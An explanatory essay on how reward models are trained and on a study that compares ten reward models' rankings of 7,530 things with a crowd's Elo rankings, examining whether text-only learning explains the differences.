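# Can reward models learn human values from text alone?

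## How a reward model learns from text, and what grounding means

A reward model is a network that gives a numerical score to an answer, and its developers train it to predict which of two answers people prefer. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found that ten such models ranked the universe, gravity and breathing much lower than a crowd of internet users had. The models gave most of the top places to words for feelings and prized states of mind, such as "unconditional love".

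Companies use reward models to train chatbots. The chatbot produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the reward model takes the place of people because asking them millions of times would be impractical. If the scores leave out something that people care about, this stage of training will not restore it. Christian and colleagues suggested that the models might be missing the inputs that come with living in a body, since they learned about value from language alone. They made this suggestion in one sentence of their paper and did not test it. Judging it requires knowing what a reward model learns, from whom, and what a body could add.

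### From text to a score

All ten reward models started from a base model, which is a language model that its developer has already trained on a large body of text. The base models here came from Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 family. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how such training works. Software cuts the text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks), and the model encodes each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next, then adjusts the network to make that token slightly more probable in that context and the others slightly less. After "she took a deep", for example, it might raise the probability of "breath" and lower that of "hole". Developers repeat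 this over hundreds of billions of words, and tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The model isn't separately taught whether breathing is good, so anything the vectors encode about the value of breathing comes from the contexts in which the word appears.

The next stage uses human raters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each marked with the answer the rater preferred. These marked pairs are called preference data. The team then removed a language model's last layer, which turns vectors into next-token probabilities, and had the network output a single number instead. The method has changed little since. *Nemotron-Cascade*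 (2025) describes a reward model built in much the same way from a language model with 72 billion parameters, and *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes others that help train chat models in production.

A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 ties the numbers to the raters' choices. Write rA for the score of answer A and rB for the score of answer B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

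If replies A and B have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers A is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as A's lead grows. Christian and colleagues gave a small reward model with two billion parameters the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded its score for every token in its vocabulary as the reply. "LOVE" scored 4.562 and "miracle" 3.859, a difference of 0.703. The probability of preferring "LOVE" is therefore 1/(1 + exp(-0.703)), or about 0.67. In effect, the model predicts that a rater who saw both replies would choose "LOVE" about 67% of the time, even if no rater ever saw that pair.

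Training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' choices. For each pair, the program uses the current scores to compute the probability of the rater's actual choice, then raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the other's. The size of the adjustment is proportional to how far that probability fell short of 100%. If a rater had picked "LOVE" over "miracle", the shortfall would have been 33 percentage points, while a choice that already had a probability of 99% would barely change the scores.

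Only differences between scores enter the formula. Adding 100 to both scores in the example would not change the 67%, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility. This matters when comparing models, because the average score across tokens for the same question was about -30 in one of the ten models and about 17 in another. Christian and colleagues compared rankings, which avoids this problem but discards the size of the gaps between scores. In the small model's ranking, "miraculous" (3.875) is above "miracle" (3.859), although the formula gives only about a 50% chance that it would be preferred.

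Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted about 72% of the choices made by the raters they had learned from and about 70% of those made by other raters, so they did roughly as well as a second rater would have. But the raters' choices are an imperfect guide. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as judgments that people make under instructions and time pressure, and notes that a rater may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

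People did only a small part of the judging in the data behind several of the ten models. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of 81,973 pairs, of which people judged 13,930, or 17%. The language model GPT-4 labelled another 8,504. ArmoRM, itself one of the ten models, labelled the remaining 59,539, about half of which concern mathematics. The small model in the worked example learned from a later version of this collection, according to its page on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. By then Skywork, which developed the data, had removed 4,957 pairs that overlapped with a standard test. What raters know from having bodies had little chance to influence the labels in data of this kind.

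Part of a reward model's skill seems to predate the preference data. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, which presents the method behind the same small model, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) froze a language model and trained only a new scoring layer on top of it. This version picked the preferred answer in 63.8% of pairs it had not seen in training, against 72.1% when they trained the whole network. Guessing would give 50%, so more than half of the improvement over guessing was available from vectors that the preference data had not changed. The starting model had already been trained to follow instructions, however, so the result does not isolate what plain text contributes.

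### Judging the answer and judging the thing

Raters compare answers, not the things the answers describe. Suppose a user asks how black holes form, and one answer is clear and the other muddled. The rater picks the clear one, and that choice gives no information about whether black holes are good. For borderline cases in their final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, a question about service. Only about 1% of the prompts in their training data for the reward model requested a moral judgment, and about 8% requested opinionated content. They also said that their procedure captures the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, and not "human values" in any broader sense.

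A score therefore reflects both how well a token fits as a reply and how valuable the thing it names is. In the small model, "LOVE" scored 4.562 and "love" 4.344. Capital letters don't make love more valuable, but they add 0.218 to the score, nearly a third of the gap between "LOVE" and "miracle". Christian and colleagues also found that many tokens score badly as answers to both "the best thing ever" and "the worst thing ever", and that a few, such as the non-committal "depends", score well on both. If scores measured value alone, one ranking would be the reverse of the other.

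The scores still provide some evidence about value. When the prompt asks for the greatest thing ever, a fitting reply has to name something great, so replies that fit better usually name things of greater worth. But the most fitting reply may not name the greatest thing. "Love" is the customary reply to such a question, and "gravity" is an odd one, even from somebody who would admit after a moment's thought that there could be no love without it. The crowd users instead saw two things side by side, with pictures, and chose which they ranked higher. A person could pick gravity there and say "love" in conversation without contradicting themselves.

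### Three kinds of grounding

The suggestion about bodies concerns grounding, which is a link between a word and what it stands for that runs through perception, action or feeling, and not only through other words. The symbol grounding problem, an old dispute in philosophy, is about how words inside a machine could acquire meaning of their own. Writers use "grounding" loosely, sometimes for less than this definition requires. Coelho Mollo and Millière count five senses. Two of them matter for valuation, as does a kind of grounding that psychologists have studied more recently. The word "breathing" can illustrate all three.

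Referential grounding is the connection between a word and the thing in the world it is about. The name "Paris" and a map of Paris, for example, are both about the city. The word "breathing" is grounded in this sense if it picks out the actual movement of air in and out of lungs. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some text-only models can achieve this grounding, particularly after training on human feedback, and that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for it.

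Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to what a person sees, hears, touches and does. "Breathing", for example, would be connected to the sound of a sleeper in the next room or the effort of blowing out a candle. Coelho Mollo and Millière use the example of "football", which is linked to kicking, the look of a pitch and the sound of the ball. They point out that such links connect one representation to another within the same system, so the links alone don't explain how either representation comes to be about the world.

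Bodily grounding connects a word to sensations from inside the body, which psychologists call interoceptive. It connects "breathing", for example, to the tightness of holding one's breath and the relief of letting it go. In *Interoceptive grounding of conceptual knowledge*, Barca, Diana and colleagues (2026) asked 40 Italian-speaking women to sort 40 words by whether they experienced each one through internal sensations, such as a beating heart or a rumbling stomach, or through the five senses. They expected the women to link abstract words, especially emotional ones, to internal sensations. They cite earlier ratings of more than 32,000 English words, in which people linked abstract words to internal sensations more strongly than they did concrete words. *Development of Abstract Word Knowledge* attributes some, but not all, of that difference to words for emotions.

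If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, a model can refer to breathing without ever having been short of breath. But a theory of reference doesn't settle whether the model can also rank breathing as highly as people do.

### The text-only explanation

The text-only explanation is the hypothesis that reward models rank things differently from people because they learned value from language without experience. It packs four claims together:

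1. Reward models rank physical things too low and emotion words too high.
2. People's valuations of such things rest partly on experience.
3. Text does not carry that part.
4. Its absence causes the difference.

Any of these could fail while the others hold. "Too low" here means too low compared with the judgments of 12,515 volunteers, who, as Christian and colleagues acknowledge, are not a representative sample, so the model's ranking could differ from theirs without either being right.

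Experience more plausibly plays a role in how people rank some items than others. Anyone who has choked knows the worth of breathing in a way that is hard to put into words. But nobody has experienced the universe as a whole. A person may well rank it first by reasoning that it contains everything else on the list, and text can convey that argument.

The people who wrote the text had bodies and wrote about them constantly, so anyone who argues that text leaves out bodily experience has to claim that its traces there are too faint or too lopsided for a model to learn from. Emotion words are a problem for this claim. They have some of the closest ties to bodily feeling, so if a lack of feeling simply lowered a word's score, "love" and "bliss" should suffer more than "gravity", yet they score highest. A defender could reply that writers praise love openly and at length but take gravity and breathing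 for granted, so text inflates the score for love and deflates the other two. If so, much of the problem may lie in writers' habits rather than the missing body, and a text-only model might do better with different text.

The causal claim is the hardest to establish, because the first three could all be true even if something else caused the gap. The gap could also come from an unrepresentative crowd with a different task, a prompt that favours customary one-word replies, training against harmful answers, a bonus for common words, or biases that reward models inherit from their base models, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. The direct test would be to change what a model learns from, keep the rest of its training the same, and see whether its ranking moves towards the human one.

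## Ten reward models compared with a crowd's ranking of 7,530 things

The claim that reward models rank physical things too low and emotion words too high rests on a single comparison. Christian and colleagues wanted an outside check on whether reward models can stand in for human judgment. They had ten reward models score items that internet users had ranked through nearly two million choices, then looked at where the rankings differed.

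### How the crowd made its ranking

The human ranking comes from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two items, such as "Bike lane" and "Sliced bread", each with a picture, and asks "Which do you rank higher?" Visitors can pick one, skip the pair or ask for more information. The items are things, people and concepts from Wikipedia, and users can add new ones. By 10 January 2025, when Christian and colleagues collected the data, 12,515 users had made 1,805,124 choices among 7,530 items.

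That is about 144 choices per user and 479 appearances per item, but some items appeared far more often than others. "Evolution" came up 3,195 times and the rapper Mac Miller six times. The items form about 28.3 million possible pairs, so the crowd judged at most 6% of them directly. The site fills in the rest with Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo developed to rank chess players.

Under this system every item has a rating, and the gap between two ratings gives the probability that one item will beat the other. After each choice the winner gains points and the loser drops some, and the change is larger if the result was a surprise. Life Ranker, another site where visitors choose between pairs, publishes the formulas it uses:

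E_A = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B - R_A)/400))

new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A - E_A)

R_A and R_B are the ratings of items A and B, E_A is the probability that A wins, and S_A is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses. K limits how far one choice can move a rating. Life Ranker starts every item at 1,200 and sets K at 32. If an item rated 1,200 is paired with one rated 1,500, the lower-rated item has about a 15% chance of winning. A win raises its rating by 32 × 0.85, or about 27 points, while a loss lowers it by about 5.

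The first formula is the Bradley-Terry formula from reward model training, in different units. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, so the small reward model's gap of 0.703 between "LOVE" and "miracle" would be about 122 points. The crowd's ratings and the models' scores are the same kind of number, since both predict which of two competitors a person will choose.

An item's rating settles only after many choices. With Life Ranker's settings, an item that won its first six pairs, all against opponents rated 1,200, would rise only to about 1,286. That rating implies a 62% chance of beating such opponents, even though the item has beaten them every time. EloEverything may use other settings, but no system can place an item reliably after six appearances. Some of the disagreement between the crowd and the models must come from this noise, mostly among items that users had added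 recently.

### The ten models and their question

The ten models had between 2 billion and 27 billion parameters. Four were built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. They ranked from 2nd to 31st on the leaderboard of RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score.

Christian and colleagues had each model score every name on the crowd's list as a reply to the question "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" Their earlier question had asked for a one-word answer, but they reworded it because the names average 2.1 words and include "Freedom of the press" and a twelve-word title about the beliefs of the Latter-day Saints. They also tried a version that asked what humans most prefer, but the ranks they discuss come from the "greatest ever" question.

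They then converted the models' scores and the crowd's ratings into ranks. Tied items received the average of the places they shared, which is why breathing ranked 16.5. The procedures still differed, because visitors to EloEverything always compared one item with another, while a model scored each name alone, as a reply to a question. Sorting those scores produced the model's ranking.

### How far the rankings agree

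Christian and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau runs from -1 for a reversed ranking through 0 for an unrelated one to 1 for an identical one. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + tau)/2.

The average tau between a model and the crowd was 0.29, so a typical model ordered 64.5% of pairs the same way the crowd did. A random ranking would match the crowd on about 50%. The lowest tau for any model was 0.22 (61% of pairs) and the highest was 0.39 (69.5%). The models agreed more with each other than with the crowd, with an average tau of 0.55 (77.5%).

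Whether 64.5% is low depends on how often people agree with one another. The site's records do not show which user made which choice, so nobody can calculate that from these data. One visitor's own ranking of all the things might match the crowd's on 65% of pairs, or on 85%. The contractors hired by Ouyang and colleagues agreed about 73% of the time, but they were judging answers, which is a different task.

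The models agree more closely with one another than with the crowd, so they share something that sets them apart from it. Possible explanations include learning from text, the question, the use of names without pictures, the two families of base model and, for some of the ten, overlapping preference data.

All ten models learned from text alone, without experience, so this cannot explain why some came closer to the crowd's ranking than others. Their Spearman correlations with the crowd, another measure of how well two rankings agree, varied widely, from 0.29 to 0.54. The model in 2nd place on RewardBench had the lowest correlation, and a model with three billion parameters in 19th place had the highest. Evidently, being better at predicting which answer a rater will prefer did not bring a model's ranking of things closer to the crowd's.

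The models' favourites varied too. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one chose "Compassion" and one chose "Imagination". Another put "Sports bra" first, and another chose *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and mathematics. The crowd ranked these last two 2,167th and 3,997th. Theories of value, including those that tie values to having a body, don't seem to explain why a model would rank "Sports bra" first.

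The models agreed less with the crowd at both ends of its list. The average tau was 0.19 among the crowd's top 100 items (59.5% of pairs in the same order) and 0.08 among its bottom 100 (54%). Some weakening was inevitable, because items near the same end of the list have similar ratings, which makes their order harder to predict. But similar ratings don't explain why most of the models placed the Holocaust, which the crowd ranked last, much higher.

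Writers condemn the Holocaust about as consistently as they condemn anything, so the models' training text contained the crowd's verdict many times over. The mismatch more likely comes from the question, which asked for the greatest thing ever. Once a reply is hopelessly wrong for that question, there is little reason for a reward model to score it differently from other hopeless replies. A model's rank for an item can therefore be far from the crowd's even when its training text contained the relevant judgment.

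### Where the rankings differ

Christian and colleagues report that the models systematically undervalued concepts to do with nature and life, and technological ones as well. They give these ranks, along with others for sexual terms and one identity group:

| Item | Crowd's rank | Models' average rank | Models' placing among 7,530 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 | top 4% |
| Gravity | 7 | 320 | top 4% |
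| Breathing | 16.5 | 321 | top 4% |
| Technology | 47.5 | 633.5 | top 8% |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 | top 53% |
| Computer | 95.5 | 1,352.5 | top 18% |
| Sex | 69.5 | 2,022.5 | top 27% |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 | top 79% |
| Black people | 202.55 | 6,591 | top 88% |

The emotion words at the top of the models' rankings included "Unconditional love", "Imagination", "Hope" and "Happiness". Christian and colleagues wrote that the differences between the models' rankings and the crowd's "may reflect blindspots in learning value through language or literary reference alone", without other inputs to convey "embodied human experience".

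An item that falls from first place to rank 320 still stands above more than 7,200 of the 7,530 items. The three nature items dropped by between 304 and 319 places, while "Electronics" dropped by nearly 3,900, "Human sexual activity" by nearly 5,900 and "Black people" by nearly 6,400. If a larger drop means a model understands less, these models understood nature best.

Christian and colleagues also plotted the items with the largest gaps between the crowd's and the models' rankings. Nine of the ten items that the crowd ranked highest relative to the models are sexual acts or terms for the body, and the tenth is "Black people". The ten that the models ranked highest relative to the crowd include the pop group BTS, the band Boygenius, the wrestler CM Punk, the footballer Johan Cruyff, the investor Charlie Munger and "Fully Automated Luxury Communism", and none of the ten is an emotion word.

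The crowd also ranked the models' emotion words highly. It placed "Love" 5th, "Unconditional love" 59th, "Imagination" 64th and "Compassion" 73rd, all within the top 1% of the list. The crowd and the models therefore agreed that these four belong among the greatest things and differed only on their order near the top. The paper gives no crowd rank for "Hope" or "Happiness".

The models' averages need a caution of their own. Christian and colleagues call them mean ranks, yet all nine are whole or half numbers. The mean of ten ranks can end in any tenth, such as 320.3 or 633.8, and the chance that nine of them would all happen to end in .0 or .5 is about one in two million. The median of ten whole ranks, halfway between the fifth and the sixth, always ends that way. The figures are therefore probably medians. (The crowd's rank of 202.55 for "Black people" looks like a misprint for 202.5, because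 ties can produce only whole and half ranks.)

A median does not show how widely the models differed, and at least one model scored the universe very highly. When the question asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Llama-based model with eight billion parameters gave "Universe" the 17th highest score in its vocabulary. "LIFE", in capitals, was among the top 20 in all ten models when Christian and colleagues counted only the tokens that the Gemma and Llama families share. These results are for single words and a slightly different question, so they cannot be converted into ranks on the crowd's list. They do show that a reward model that learns from text alone can score the universe or life very highly.

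### What imperfect agreement produces by itself

The crowd ranked the universe first, so in any other ranking it could only keep its place or fall. Items in 7th or 17th place had only slightly more room to rise. Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. Similarly, the pupil who comes first in mathematics at a school will usually place well in history but not first, and that lower place isn't evidence that the history teachers undervalue mathematicians.

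A rough calculation shows how far the crowd's favourites should have fallen for this reason alone. If the values behind both rankings follow bell curves, a tau of 0.29 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of sin(π × 0.29/2), or 0.44. First place among 7,530 items lies about 3.82 standard deviations above the average, so such an item would typically lie 3.82 × 0.44, or 1.68, standard deviations above the average on a model's curve. About 4.6% of items lie higher than that, so the crowd's first item should rank around 350th, compared with the universe's rank of 320 in the models.

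The same steps give an expected rank for each of the others:

| Item | Crowd's rank | Rank expected from imperfect agreement | Models' average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | about 350 | 320 |
| Gravity | 7 | about 630 | 320 |
| Breathing | 16.5 | about 780 | 321 |
| Technology | 47.5 | about 1,020 | 633.5 |
| Electronics | 78 | about 1,160 | 3,966 |
| Computer | 95.5 | about 1,220 | 1,352.5 |
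| Sex | 69.5 | about 1,130 | 2,022.5 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | about 1,010 | 5,913 |
| Black people | 202.55 | about 1,490 | 6,591 |

The models rank the universe almost exactly where expected, and gravity and breathing higher than expected. Christian and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate undervaluation, which would, if anything, have favoured items with unusually large falls in rank. The calculation treats the published averages as medians. If they are true means, the expected rank numbers are larger, because a few models with very poor ranks can raise a mean a lot. The expected rank for the universe would then be about 800, and nature would look even better by comparison.

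The calculation assumes bell curves, and individual items scatter widely around the expected ranks. In any one model, about a third of items in the same position as the universe would land outside the range from 40 to 1,600. The calculation therefore cannot show that the models overvalue breathing, but it removes the reason for thinking that they undervalue it, since an average rank of 321 needs no special explanation. The ranks of "Human sexual activity" and "Black people" do need one, as does the rank of "Electronics", though less strongly.

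Regression also applies when the comparison starts from the models' rankings. An item that a model ranks first should rank around 350th with the crowd, but the crowd ranked "Unconditional love" 59th and "Compassion" 73rd. Someone who started from the models' favourites could report that people undervalue compassion, and that report would have the same weakness.

Part of the original contrast remains. The models seem to rank emotion words higher than the crowd's ranking would predict, and nature words about where it would predict. An item that the crowd ranks 59th should rank about 1,080th in a typical model, but "Unconditional love" ranked first in five of the ten. Part of that gap comes from choosing the example after seeing the results, as with the universe. But most of the models' other top words are also about emotion, and a pattern across a whole class of words is harder to explain by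 luck.

If the models rank emotion words higher than the crowd does but don't rank nature lower, that fits the text-only explanation less well than the pattern Christian and colleagues described. The models may rank emotion words higher for another reason, such as a question that invites a warm answer or their tendency to reward positive and common words.

The fair comparison sets nature against other items that the crowd ranked about as high, such as "Gravity" (7th) against "Love" (5th), or "Water" (2nd) against "Knowledge" (4th). Christian and colleagues plotted the crowd's top five items across the ten models but gave no average for love, water or knowledge. They published their code and the models' scores, so anyone could sort the crowd's top 100 items into nature, emotion, technology and other categories, then compare the models' ranks within narrow bands of crowd rank. If nature still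 came out well below emotion, the contrast would be secure, but finding out which of the two was out of place would require comparing both with neutral items.

### One thing under two names

Some items on the crowd's list mean nearly the same thing, so their ranks give a rough measure of how much the wording matters. The clearest pair is "Sex" and "Human sexual activity". The crowd ranked "Sex" at 69.5 and "Human sexual activity" slightly higher, at 45. In the models' rankings, "Human sexual activity" is almost 3,900 places below "Sex". People draw on the same experience of sex under either name, so the models' lack of experience cannot explain this gap.

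The technology items show a similar pattern. The crowd ranked "Technology", "Electronics" and "Computer" within 48 places of one another, but the models' average ranks for them span more than 3,300 places. Electronics includes computers, so it is hard to imagine someone who thinks computers are rather good and electronics mediocre. As a reply, though, "Electronics" reads like the name of a shop department.

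The text-only explanation has another problem with technology. People write about computers constantly, often about their value to users, and understanding what a computer is for doesn't require a body. If text failed to convey the value of bodily things in particular, technology should have fallen comparatively little in the ranking. "Technology" itself did, but it still fell more places than breathing, and "Electronics" fell about thirteen times as far.

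Differences in wording therefore moved some items by thousands of places, while the finding about nature consists of shifts of about 300. Only a fairly careful study could detect an effect of missing experience amid that much noise. Such a study could score several names for each thing, such as "breathing", "taking a breath" and "the air in your lungs", and average the scores before comparing.

### Sex, identity and safety training

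The crowd ranked sex highly, and the models ranked it far lower than imperfect agreement would predict. This should be the best case for the text-only explanation, because people know sex through their bodies. But breathing is also bodily, and its average rank was 321. Anyone who attributes the low rank of sex to the models' lack of a body has to explain why that lack didn't also lower the rank of breathing.

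Training against harmful answers affects how reward models score sex but not how they score breathing. Developers want chatbots to avoid sexual content where it is unwelcome, and preference data can teach a reward model to give it low scores. Christian and colleagues favour this explanation. People can easily tell whether a sexual term is proper, as in a health lesson, or offensive, but a model that has to give one number to a phrase without context may score it low because some uses are offensive.

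A detail in their appendix supports them. They listed the most probable first tokens in several Gemma language models' answers about the greatest thing ever. "Sex" was among the top 20 for the seven-billion-parameter base model, which had learned only to predict text, but not for the version that Google had trained further as an assistant. This is only one of the five base models they listed, and it is older than the models behind the ten reward models.

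The rank of "Black people" is more concerning, because a system trained on these scores might learn to avoid or demean a group of people. The rank may reflect the question rather than a negative rating of the group, since naming any ethnic group as the greatest thing ever is a strange and possibly offensive answer that a cautious rater would mark down. Christian and colleagues also added up each token's scores for "the best thing ever" and "the worst thing ever". In the small Gemma-based model, "Germans", "Asians", "Africans" and "Whites" were all among the 20 lowest totals. A model that simply rated these groups as bad would have given them high scores for "the worst thing ever".

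Christian and colleagues point out that avoidance can do harm too. If a chatbot learns that mentioning a group is risky in any context, it may leave that group out of answers where it belongs, which they call linguistic erasure. The largest gaps in the comparison bear on what text can teach because they could plausibly come from the later stages of training, when developers decide what an assistant should avoid.

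### Who chose, and what they saw

The crowd's ranking also has faults. Visitors came to the site because they enjoy ranking things, they had no incentive to answer truthfully, and a few of them may have made a large share of the choices. The ranking also seems to reflect the tastes of this particular crowd. "Information" and "Knowledge" are 3rd and 4th, "Electronics" is only five places behind "Compassion", and "Human sexual activity" is ahead of "Unconditional love". A sample of nurses or grandparents might well have produced a different list, and a different conclusion about which items the models undervalue.

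The visitors also answered a different question from the models. They gave a personal opinion on "Which do you rank higher?", which leaves the standard open. One visitor may choose whatever is more important, which favours the universe and gravity, and another whatever is more enjoyable. The models' question, "What is the greatest ever?", invites praise. It is also a stock phrase in arguments about sports players, which may have helped Johan Cruyff. Visitors also saw pictures, and a photograph of a galaxy can affect a choice in ways that the word "universe" does not.

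Familiarity probably accounts for some of the items at the other extreme. A visitor who has never heard of Boygenius will tend to choose whatever appears beside it. A reward model's base model was trained on text about the band, mostly written by people who like it. The model could therefore rank Boygenius higher than the crowd does because its training covered the band and many visitors don't know it, which is the reverse of what the text-only explanation describes.

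Another site's ranking provides a check on EloEverything's. From 2010 until the end of 2022, the firm Big Spaceship ran a site called Most Awesomest Thing Ever, which showed visitors two random items and asked which they liked better. It ranked the items by wins and losses rather than Elo ratings. In January 2022 its list had 4,418 items, with the universe 3rd, life 5th, Earth 6th and water 9th, so the universe's high place on EloEverything was not peculiar to that site's users or formula. The internet, the computer and Wi-Fi were also in the top ten, but love was not, so this crowd too seems to have spent a good deal of time online. The check is only partial because both sites drew their items from Wikipedia, and the word "awesomest" must have encouraged visitors to think of vast or marvellous things.

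Teleportation and time travel came first and second on that list, ahead of water. No visitor had experienced either one, but people learned to value them from novels, films and talk.

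## Reward models that prefer "love" and reward models that prefer "freedom"

Reward models seem to rank emotion words higher than the crowd's choices would predict. Lack of experience is only one possible cause. The question may favour such words no matter who answers it, and a reward model may also inherit preferences from its base model. Christian and colleagues examined the question's influence in their 2025 study of the ten models, and in 2026 they traced the models' preferences back to their base models.

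### Scoring every token

The 2025 team used each of the ten models to score every possible one-token reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 256,000 tokens for a Gemma-based model and 128,000 for a Llama-based one, including words in many languages, word fragments, emoji and bits of code. Scoring them all ensured that the team found each model's highest-scoring one-token reply, which a sample could have missed.

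Eight of the ten models gave their highest score to some spelling of "love", one to "LIFE" and one to "freedom". The model that scored "freedom" highest has three billion parameters and is built on Llama. Its developer used the same preference data to train the small Gemma-based model that scored "LOVE" highest. The two models' other high-scoring words also differ. The Gemma-based model's top 20 include "wonder", "hope", "bliss" and "sonder" (the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own), while the Llama-based model's include "opportunity", "discovery" and "experience".

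This contrast is easy to exaggerate. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" 3.359 and "LOVE" 3.250. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that gap into only about a 53% chance that a rater who saw both replies would choose "freedom".

Christian and colleagues also found that sharing a base model explained about 27% of the variation in how similar two models' rankings were. The models' closeness on the RewardBench leaderboard predicted similarity much better, and once the team accounted for it, the base model added only a little. The two factors are hard to separate with only ten models, because three of the four Gemma-based models took the top three places. Separating them requires training reward models that differ only in their base model, which the team did in 2026.

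### What the question favours

The team compared the scores with two lists of words that experts had rated for sentiment, one on a scale from -5 to 5. Words rated more positive got higher scores. In eight of the ten models, the scores also rose more steeply among positive words than among negative ones, so they differed more between "good" and "wonderful" than between "bad" and "dreadful".

When the question asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher instead. Half of the models now separated negative words more sharply than positive ones. People show a similar effect. Given two holidays, one with great attractions and serious drawbacks and one with neither, they tend to pick the first both when asked which they prefer and when asked which to cancel.

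A question about the greatest thing ever favours emotion words, whatever the model knows about the world. Goodness is part of the meaning of "bliss", so anyone who has learned the word, even from a dictionary, can tell that it fits. Seeing that gravity is good takes reasoning, for instance that it holds the air and the oceans to the Earth, and a one-word reply leaves no room for that. A physicist would face the same difficulty despite having a body. The team did not ask people the question, so their data cannot show how many would answer "gravity". Their question for the crowd's list still asked for "the greatest ever", so it probably kept much of the bias towards emotion words.

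Another of their calculations removes part of the problem by subtracting each token's score for "the worst thing ever" from its score for "the best thing ever". How well a token suits any question of this kind affects both scores equally and cancels out, so the difference comes closer to measuring how good the thing is. In eight models, words such as "joy", "happiness", "love" and "kindness" still ranked highest. But in a Llama-based model with eight billion parameters, "pizza" came first, and "bacon", "chocolate" and "tacos" also ranked above "LOVE". In ArmoRM, "happiness" came first, followed by "chocolate" and "pizza". In three models, "cancer" came last.

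The value of pizza depends on having a mouth, and these models learned about it from text alone. This is some evidence against the view that text leaves out the value of bodily things in general. But the evidence is limited, because "pizza" is a common joke answer to such questions and these two models' rankings are unusual. They put "Sports bra" and *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first on the crowd's list.

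Common words also tended to score higher, in eight of the ten models for the "greatest" question. But positive words are more common in English than negative ones, and after adjusting for sentiment, the pattern held in only five models for "greatest" and two for "best", though the number rose from seven to eight for "worst". A bonus for common words therefore explains little of the high scores for emotion words, and it cannot explain why "felicity" and "sonder" ranked so high. Christian and colleagues suspected that the bonus comes from the base models, which learn to give common tokens high probabilities.

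### Agency and communion

In the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues looked for other things that reward models might inherit. They gave ten leading reward models 54 questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst. The questions in each half combined three adjectives, such as "greatest", with three endings, such as "of all time", and three ways of asking for a one-word answer.

The researchers sorted words using a dictionary psychologists had built around two broad kinds of human concern. Agency covers an individual's own goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion covers relationships with others, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". For each question, the researchers found the median rank each model gave to agency words and to communion words.

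On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43, so the two families' averages were a little under half a standard deviation apart. The families still overlap a great deal. If the results follow bell curves, a random result from the family that ranked a kind of word higher will exceed a random result from the other family about 61% of the time.

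The ten highest-scoring tokens show what the difference amounts to where it matters most, since training a chatbot pushes it towards high-scoring answers:

| Average number among the top ten tokens | Gemma-based models | Llama-based models |
|---|---|---|
| Communion words | 5 | 3.67 |
| Agency words | 0 | 2.33 |
| Other tokens | 5 | 4 |

Communion words outnumber agency words in both columns. The Llama-based models rate "freedom" higher than the Gemma-based models do, but most Llama-based models still rate "love" above "freedom".

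The negative questions test whether these differences reflect values. A model that treats freedom as good should rank "freedom" low as an answer to "the worst thing ever", whereas one that merely favors the word would rank it high for any question. The rankings did reverse on the negative questions, with Gemma-based models ranking agency words higher and Llama-based models ranking communion words higher. A second dictionary, of moral words, gave less consistent results. Rankings of words about care also reversed, but the same family ranked words about authority, loyalty and sanctity higher on both kinds of question. Those differences may have more to do with which words a model favors in any answer than with what it treats as good.

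### Writing the difference between two models as a reward

To find where the split began, Christian and colleagues ranked 82 agency and communion nouns by their probability as replies in two language models, Gemma 2 (two billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (three billion). The same split appeared in the assistant versions of both models and in the pretrained versions, which had not yet been trained as assistants or made into reward models.

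The team then compared whole vocabularies, using a result from the mathematics of reinforcement learning. Training against a reward model usually includes a penalty for straying too far from the original language model. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability for a reply is proportional to

P1(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/k)

Here P1(y|x) is the original model's probability of giving reply y to question x, r(x, y) is the reward for that reply, and k sets the strength of the penalty. Write P2 for the trained model's probabilities. Solving for the reward gives

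r(x, y) = c(x) + k × log(P2(y|x)/P1(y|x))

The term c(x) is the same for every reply to a question, so it does not affect their ranking. The formula recovers the reward from the two models alone, and under mild conditions it works even if neither model was trained from the other. Anyone can therefore calculate the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama, which is called the implicit reward.

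Suppose Gemma gave "Freedom" a probability of 10% and Llama gave it 40%. The log ratio would be log(4), or 1.39. If Gemma gave "Love" 40% and Llama gave it 10%, its log ratio would be -1.39.

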